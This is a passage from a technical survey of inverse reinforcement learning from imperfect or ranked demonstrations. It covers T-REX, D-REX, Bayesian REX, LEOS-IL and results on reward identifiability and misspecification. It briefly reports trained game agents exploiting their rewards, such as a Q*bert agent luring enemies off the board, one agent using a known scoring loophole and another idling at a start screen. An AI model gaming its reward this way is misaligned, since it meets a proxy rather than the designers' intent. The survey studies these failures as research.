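| Seaquest | 600 / 747 | 720 / 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 / 1,033 | 930 / 1,123 | 624 |

Each algorithm beat its best demonstration in all but one game. A method that aims to match the demonstrator could not be expected to do this. The results somewhat overstate the algorithms' performance, because they come from the best of three training runs, and picking that run requires the true score.

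Survival alone explains part of D-REX's success. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, the agent with the constant reward also beat D-REX's best demonstration. In Enduro and Seaquest, an agent can last indefinitely by doing nothing, so the constant reward was useless and D-REX must have learned more than how to survive. But the researchers had to add four examples of doing nothing, ranked below everything else, because without them the agent sometimes sat at the start screen and collected small rewards.

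A high score is also weak evidence that the learned reward is right. In Q\*bert, T-REX's reward correlated poorly with the true score, and its agent won by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. D-REX's agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. In Pong, T-REX learned a reward that was higher for long games without a clear winner.

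T-REX scored nothing in Hero, which involves finding a way through a maze while pursuing several objectives. It had similar failures when it learned from recordings of novice human players. It beat the best human in three of five games, but scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best human scored 2,600, and fell well short in Ms Pacman.

The robot results are also mixed. From the worst demonstrations of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, T-REX learned to cover a distance of 46.9, compared with 12.5 for the best demonstration and 199 for an agent trained on the true reward. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it covered only 7.3, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration. D-REX beat its best demonstration by 77% on Hopper and 418% on HalfCheetah, although GAIL did even better on Hopper.

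The ranking does not have to be perfect. On Hopper, Brown and colleagues found that T-REX tolerated errors in about 15% of pairs. They also paid online workers to compare videos of the games, and the workers' majority verdicts matched the true ranking for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. With these verdicts, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, but it failed completely in Enduro, where the verdicts were least accurate. For a learner who is improving, the chronological order of the attempts can replace the ranking. This worked about as well as the true ranking in most of the robot tests.

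### How much worse is noisier?

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but ignores their size. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) show that if the reward could score three trajectories freely, D-REX's loss would put the middle one exactly halfway between the others, whether the noise levels were 0%, 50% and 100% or 0%, 1% and 100%.

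Chen and colleagues added noise to fully trained agents in five Atari games and five robot tasks. Performance followed an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve whose position and steepness varied by task. On average, the fitted curves explained 99.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption.

Their method, self-supervised reward regression, estimates this curve without access to the true reward. Adversarial IRL first learns a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations. The algorithm adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy trajectories with the rough reward, and fits a sigmoid to the scores. It then trains a new reward so that each trajectory's total reward matches the sigmoid's value at that trajectory's noise level. The rough reward is reliable only for behaviour close to the policy it was trained against, so Chen and colleagues also add noise during adversarial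 IRL.

The learned rewards' correlations with the true reward were 0.94 on HalfCheetah, 0.94 on Hopper and 0.97 on Ant, compared with 0.85, −0.02 and 0.62 for D-REX. When D-REX's loss was used on the new method's noisy trajectories, the correlation was 0.88 on Hopper but only 0.20 on Ant, so most of the gain came from better trajectories on Hopper and from the curve on Ant. The final policies scored between 2.6 and 3.4 times as much as the average demonstration, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 times for D-REX. For both methods, the researchers trained these policies on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true one.

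They also taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five weak demonstrations. Three quarters of its strokes succeeded, compared with a fifth for adversarial IRL, and the successful ones returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations.

The lawn remains a problem for this method. Adversarial IRL gives a high reward to whatever the demonstrator does, so noise lowers the estimated score even when it corrects one of her habits. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, add that the damage from noise depends on whether it occurs in a state that matters, and that adding noise to a single policy produces only some kinds of bad behaviour. They learned comparable or better rewards by degrading policies in more systematic ways.

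### A distribution over rewards

Many rewards fit any given ranking. Bayesian IRL would assign a probability to each, but for an Atari game it needed more than ten hours of training per sample. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian REX, an algorithm that removed this obstacle.

A neural network first learns 64 features of the game screen. It trains on T-REX's ranking loss and on tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the next frame. The features then stay fixed, and the reward is once again a weighted sum, w·φ(s). With f(τ) for the feature counts of a demonstration, the posterior is

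P(w | ranking) ∝ P(w) × Π exp(βw·f(better)) / ( exp(βw·f(better)) + exp(βw·f(worse)) ).

The feature counts need to be computed only once. After that, scoring 12 demonstrations under a new w takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications and no planning. Drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop.

Linearity also makes a policy quick to evaluate. Its value under each sampled w is w·μ(π), so a single estimate of its feature expectations μ(π) gives its value under all 100,000 rewards. The 5th percentile of these values is a lower bound on the policy's true value that holds with 95% probability if the features and the model of the ranking are right.

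Policies trained on the mean reward beat the best demonstration in all five games tested. The bound also helped identify a misleadingly high predicted value in Beam Rider. An agent that did nothing survived for 99,994 steps and had an average predicted value of 102.5, far above the 57.6 of the best agent in the test that actually played. But its lower bound was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the agent that played.

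In Breakout, the bounds for two policies were misleading. An agent that never released the ball had a bound of 1.0, higher than the 0.5 of a weak player that scored points. A policy that scored 401 had a bound of −370, because no demonstration had scored more than 32 and the ranking didn't show whether such play was good. When Brown and colleagues added one trajectory from each policy to the ranking, the bounds changed to −13.5 and 289 respectively. A low bound can therefore mean that behaviour is unfamiliar rather than bad, much as inverse reward design could not distinguish gold from lava.

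Optimal demonstrations can be better evidence than rankings. On small grids where both methods were feasible, ordinary Bayesian IRL did significantly better than Bayesian REX when given more than five unranked optimal demonstrations, but Bayesian REX always did better when the demonstrations were suboptimal and ranked.

### Recordings of unknown quality

A car company may have a few drives by a trusted driver and thousands by people whose skill nobody has assessed. *Semi-Supervised Apprenticeship Learning* (Valko, Ghavamzadeh and Lazaric, 2012) adds such unlabelled trajectories to Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method by favouring classifiers that separate clusters of trajectories. But the max-margin method labels every policy it generates as bad, even later ones that closely resemble the expert's, so the clusters eventually merge.

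Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the maximum-entropy model instead. The work is older than its date suggests: they posted this version online in April 2026, but Audiffren and colleagues had already presented the method at a conference in 2015. Apart from a constant factor, it maximises

log-likelihood of the expert's trajectories − λ Σ s(ξ, ξ′)(w·f(ξ) − w·f(ξ′))².

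The sum covers all pairs of trajectories, labelled or not. The similarity s is close to 1 when two trajectories have nearly the same feature counts and close to 0 when they are very different, so the penalty discourages weights that give similar trajectories different rewards. For example, if two unlabelled drives differ only in their lane, the penalty for that pair pushes the lane weight towards zero and doesn't affect the collision weight.

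This is useful when the expert has an irrelevant habit. In a simulated motorway test, the single expert drive avoided collisions but also kept to the left, which the true reward did not require. With 20 unlabelled drives, the method did better than ordinary maximum-entropy IRL when at least 15% of them came from drivers with the expert's true reward, and slightly worse when none did. The penalty has no information about which drives are good, so if the unlabelled drivers differed mainly in how often they crashed, it would weaken the weight on collisions.

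### Mixed demonstrators in 2026

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) introduces LEOS-IL, a method that doesn't need a trusted set of demonstrations. It uses recordings from several people of unknown skill and assumes that everyone's data mix the same good behaviour with the same poor behaviour, in different proportions.

A classifier learns to predict who produced each recorded action. If 90% of one driver's data and 10% of another's are good, and they recorded equal amounts, a good action comes from the first driver nine times out of ten, so a prediction about the driver is also evidence about the action's quality. The algorithm alternates between estimating each person's proportion of good actions and scoring each action. It then trains a policy to collect high scores, and keeps refining the scores as the policy improves. Swapping the labels "good" and "poor"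 would fit the recordings equally well, so an expert has to check a few actions. Pan and colleagues used five checked actions and found that one worked about as well.

In the harder of two tests, only 5% to 15% of the data from each of six demonstrators was good. The table compares the true reward of the learned policies with that of the best rival method trained on the same data and that of GAIL trained on the good data alone.

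| Robot | Best rival | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,473 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,976 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 49 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

When the proportions ranged from 10% to 90%, LEOS-IL scored at least twice as high as every rival with the same data. But its task was easier than T-REX's. The good data came from a fully trained policy, so LEOS-IL had to find good behaviour that was already there. It would have none to find if every walker in the recordings crossed the lawn. The researchers also set one of its parameters to the true average share of good data, which a user would have to guess.

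Some recent methods try to outperform the demonstrator without a ranking. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025), the learner gets a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states while it imitates the expert. Part of its advantage over the expert comes from tasks in which exploring new states happens to raise the score, much as survival did in Beam Rider.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) returns to Ng and Russell's question of which rewards are possible, but allows the demonstrator to fall short of the best policy by a stated amount. Suppose a walker crosses one cell of grass when an equally long route had none. If her walk is at most 0.2 below the best by her own reward, then her penalty for a cell of grass is at most 0.2. Someone has to supply the 0.2, because it can't be inferred from the walk.

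## From 2018: Limits on inferring a reward from behaviour

Stating how far a walker may fall short of her best route, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* requires, is an assumption about how well people choose. Most reward-learning methods make a more specific one, the Boltzmann rule. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how many kinds of human input this rule can describe. Their model needs a set of options the person could have chosen from, and a grounding function ψ that translates each option into robot behaviour. The probability of choosing option c is

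P(c | R) = exp(β E[R(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β E[R(ψ(c′))]),

where R is the true reward and the sum runs over all the options.

| Input | Options | Robot behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | All possible trajectories | The trajectory itself |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
| Physical correction | All possible pushes | The planned path, with the bend that the push causes |
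| Proxy reward | All rewards the designer could have written | What the robot does under that reward |
| Off switch | Pressing it or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot or carrying on |

A robot can therefore combine a demonstration, a push and a proxy reward by multiplying three probabilities of the same form. But if people do not choose this way, all three inputs mislead it. Jeon and colleagues also warn that the robot never observes the options a demonstrator chose from and may get them wrong. For example, the walker who has never heard of the paved route did not consider it.

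### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a robot could infer without assuming any such rule. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward into a policy and contains all her skill, biases and false beliefs. A planner-reward pair is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) is the policy she follows. They assume the robot knows this policy perfectly, to set aside the problem of limited data.

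Suppose that a walker always keeps to the paving. At least four kinds of pair are compatible with this:

- She dislikes grass and chooses well.
- She likes grass and always chooses what she likes least.
- She has no preferences and keeps to the paving out of habit.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does, and looks only one step ahead.

Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Observing the demonstrator in more environments does not remove this ambiguity. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that enough well-chosen environments determine the reward up to its scale and an added constant if the demonstrator is optimal. But without that assumption, a walker who likes grass and always chooses the worst option behaves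 the same in every park as one who dislikes grass and always chooses the best.

A robot that acts without knowing the reward can do very badly, whatever policy it follows. Let M be the largest regret that any policy can have under any reward, and suppose that policy π′ has this regret under reward R. If the robot follows a policy π, its regret under R is the best possible value minus π's value. Its regret under −R is at least π's value minus π′'s value, with both values measured under R. The two regrets add up to at least M, so one of them must be at least M/2. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

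The usual way round such results is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Applying p to R gives the policy, and this takes only a few extra instructions. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The pairs based on habit, or on a reward for whatever she does, need little more than a copy of the policy, so they are close to the simplest possible.
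3. A realistic pair has to specify more than the policy, including which choices count as mistakes and how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

A preference for simplicity therefore favours the useless pairs. It also fails to distinguish a realistic pair from the pair with both signs reversed, in which the person wants the opposite and plans to avoid getting it, because reversing the signs takes hardly any extra code.

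Step 3 is a conjecture. The evidence for it is that people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements, and that many attempts to find a simple recipe have failed. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give any chosen pair a very short description. The mirror-image problem depends only on the assumption about the language.

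Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the task is hopeless. People often agree about each other's preferences and lapses, so they must share what the paper calls normative assumptions. A few of these may be enough. In the park, one could assume that the walker does better by her own reward than if she chose at random. This rules out the pair in which she picks what she likes least and the one in which she has no preferences. Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of a few features will usually rule out a reward for doing whatever she does. But we cannot tell from either assumption whether someone who crosses the lawn knows about the paved route.

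### What a second environment settles

Even a robot that knows the planner exactly cannot always recover the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the person maximises her reward plus λ times the entropy of her actions. This is the maximum causal entropy model, with λ in the role of 1/β. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Cao and colleagues proved that exactly one reward leads to π and has v as its value function:

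R(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a)v(s′).

The behaviour does not restrict v. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the behaviour gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The remaining n degrees of freedom are the values of v, which enter the reward as a shaping term averaged over the next state.

The ambiguity arises because a choice reflects both its immediate reward and the rewards it leads to. Suppose a walker can go straight home, or cross a lawn to a bench, sit there for one step and then go home. The immediate reward for crossing the lawn is d more than for going straight home, the reward for sitting on the bench is b, and λ = 1. Her log-odds of crossing are then d + γb. If γ = 0.9 and she crosses 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1. Both d = 1 with b = 0 and d = −0.8 with b = 2 fit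 this, so she may like or dislike walking on the grass.

Now suppose a walker with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5 crosses 65% of the time, with log-odds of about 0.6. The equations d + 0.9b = 1 and d + 0.5b = 0.6 have a single solution, b = 1 and d = 0.1. Cao and colleagues proved that two discount factors, or two environments, determine the reward up to an added constant if they differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails when shaping the true reward differently in each environment can produce the same reward.

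A change of environment helps here because the reward depends only on the state and the action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, only a different discount factor can reveal a shaping term.

Similar environments also make the estimate sensitive to small errors. An error of 0.01 in one walker's log-odds would change the estimate of b by 1 if the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.89, but by 0.025 if they were 0.9 and 0.5. The robot also has to know λ to find the scale of the reward.

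A deadline can take the place of a second environment. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) studied tasks with a fixed number of steps and an unchanging reward function. On the last step there are no later rewards to consider, so the person's choice reflects only immediate reward. They proved that when each action's outcome is certain, maximum-entropy behaviour reveals the total reward of every trajectory from a given start, up to a constant.

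Whether behaviour also reveals the reward of each step depends on the map. Suppose that every move takes a walker from a red square to a white one or back. Without discounting, adding 1 to the reward of every red square and subtracting 1 from that of every white one changes the total reward of all walks of the same length from the same start by the same amount, so behaviour cannot reveal the change. If the walker can also stand still on one of the squares, these walks differ in how many red squares they include, and the ambiguity disappears. More generally, if every state and action can lead to every other, a long enough task identifies the reward if and only if no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values to build a maze in which the mouse can stay put.

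Randomness in the environment can leave behaviour with no information about the reward. If the next state is completely random whatever the person does, and the reward depends only on the state, she will choose actions at random even if one state is worth 10 more than the rest.

### Which errors are harmless

These results assume that the robot has the right planner, discount factor and transition probabilities. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses which errors in these assumptions matter. One test is whether a learner with a wrong model and unlimited data would still find a reward with the same best policies as the true reward. A stricter test is whether the learned reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

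| Model the learner assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann choice, one action at a time | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong entropy weight |

The Boltzmann model therefore works under weaker conditions than its formula suggests. A learner that uses it will still find the best policy for someone who makes serious mistakes at least as often as minor ones, provided that her most frequent choice in every state is the best one. The walker who has never heard of the paved route does not meet this condition.

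None of the three models is robust to errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor may not lead to a nearly correct ranking of policies. In 2022, they had presumed that it would. They measure the distance between two rewards after removing differences in shaping and scale, so that 0 means the rewards rank policies in the same order and 1 means they rank them in the opposite order. Any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5 or more.

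This happens because a term with no effect under the assumed model can have a large effect under the true one. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 cannot detect a shaping term 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s), however large it is. Suppose Φ is 1,000 in one state and 0 elsewhere, and the correct discount factor is 0.89. The term then equals harmless shaping plus a reward of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for every entry into that state, which could outweigh everything the person cares about.

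The same thing happens with the gate that is open half the time. Rewards of 1,000 for finding it open and −1,000 for finding it locked average zero, so they look the same as two rewards of zero. If the gate is really open 51% of the time, the first pair averages 20.

Both examples need very large rewards that cancel out. A weighted sum of a few features with bounded weights often cannot produce such rewards. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward then has to satisfy the same restriction.

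They also proved that a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to an error of nearly 1 in the reward. With β = 1, someone who prefers the lawn by 0.01 chooses it 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers the paving by 0.01 chooses the lawn 49.75% of the time. A small error in these percentages is enough to reverse the inferred preference. The mistake is less serious here than the large distance implies, because the distance doesn't measure how much the person cares. Choosing the wrong route for her would reduce her reward by only 0.01.

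### How reward error grows with model error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion on a narrower question. They assume that a learner with the correct human model would find a unique set of reward parameters θ, and ask how far a slightly wrong model moves the estimate. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of the person's action and the probability the model assigns to it.

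Hong and colleagues start by showing that a model of human behaviour can be almost right and still lead a robot to infer the wrong reward. Suppose a person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and prefers high settings if θ is near 1 and low ones if it is near 0. The robot sees a single setting, 0.9, and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting within a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, the model is almost right about everyone, yet the setting is far better evidence for a θ below 0.001. They proved that such a demonstrator exists for any set of observations when actions are continuous, but they consider it unlikely in practice because the odd behaviour has to occur at exactly the actions in the data.

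Their positive result excludes such cases by requiring the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of θ. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make her more likely to. Then

average of ‖estimate − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the model's average divergence in the states the person visits, and c measures the strength of the concavity. The error is squared, so halving the bound on the error itself requires a quarter of the divergence. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task in which the concavity condition fails.

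For a wrong discount factor, they show that D is at most

2|A|R_max × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. With four actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, this allows a divergence of 7.3. Someone who always takes the same action differs from a model that picks among the four at random by only 1.4, so the bound guarantees very little here.

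The experiments are more encouraging. On three small grids with lava, the learner had to infer the value of a goal from demonstrators who underestimated the chance of slipping or were too short-sighted. In the game Lunar Lander, it had to infer the position of a landing pad. Ten people played a version of the game and often crashed before moving far enough sideways, because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these people, then gave the learner a series of human models that shifted from near-optimal play towards this policy. The reward error fell as the model improved, and no small model error caused a very large reward error.

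In each of these experiments, the learner had to find a single number, so ambiguities such as shaping could not arise. This accounts for much of the difference from Skalse and Abate's results. Skalse and Abate object to assuming that the reward is unique and to measuring error by the distance between parameters. Hong and colleagues' result is probably the better guide for a robot whose reward depends on a few distinct features, while Skalse and Abate's results are probably the better guide for a neural network that can assign a separate reward to every transition.

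### Learning from a known bias

If the robot knows how a person errs, her errors can help it infer her reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of two drivers, one with a strong preference for speed and one with a weak one. In a certain situation, both make the same manoeuvre if they plan well. If both are short-sighted, the one who cares more about speed starts to overtake and the other stays in her lane, so an observer can tell them apart.

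Chan and colleagues simulated people with different biases, because nobody knows a real person's true reward. They used 20 random environments with ten states each, and the robot had to identify one of 64 possible rewards. After 30 observed steps, every type of bias except a distorted view of gains and losses had at least one strength at which the robot learned more than from a perfectly rational person. Strong optimism helped most, followed by a tendency to treat all possible outcomes as almost equally likely. These comparisons use the best strength for each bias, and many other strengths made inference worse.

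The robot in these tests had an exact model of the bias. When it instead wrongly assumed that a biased person was just noisy, its beliefs could become less accurate than they were before it observed any behaviour. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was still better than assuming noise.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's biases. Hong and colleagues report that in 2019 Rohin Shah and others tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of similar tasks and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge.

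### Mistakes or hidden reasons

The Boltzmann rule does not have to describe mistakes at all. Economists often derive it from a random-utility model, in which a person always picks the option she values most, but part of each option's value is hidden from the observer:

U(option) = R(option) + e(option).

If the hidden parts e are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/β, the probability of choosing an option is exactly exp(βR) divided by the sum of the same expression over all options. A Gumbel distribution is a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. Daniel McFadden developed this account of choice in the 1970s, and econometricians later extended it to sequences of decisions. Kim and colleagues describe identifying the rewards in such models as equivalent to IRL.

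The two readings fit the same behaviour but lead to different advice. Suppose a walker keeps to the paving on nine days in ten, so with β = 1 the paving's reward is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 higher than the lawn's. If her walks on the lawn are mistakes, each lowers her reward by 2.2, and a robot that always chose the paving for her would raise her average reward by 0.22 per walk. If she had a good reason each time, such as a friend sitting on the grass, the same robot would lower her average reward by ln(10/9) ≈ 0.11 per walk. This is another case in which observation cannot separate two planner-reward pairs. One has a noisy planner and a simple reward, and the other has a perfect planner and a reward with a hidden part.

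The random-utility reading may also explain why people in Bobu and colleagues' experiment did not treat near-copies of a route as separate options. The formula requires each option's hidden advantages to be independent of the others', but two almost identical routes share almost all of theirs.

Preferences that the robot has no feature for can also distort the weights. If the walker likes shade and the lawn is usually shady, the robot will attribute part of the shade's appeal to the grass and underestimate how much she dislikes grass. More walks in the same park would only make it more confident in this estimate, but watching her avoid a sunny lawn could expose the error.
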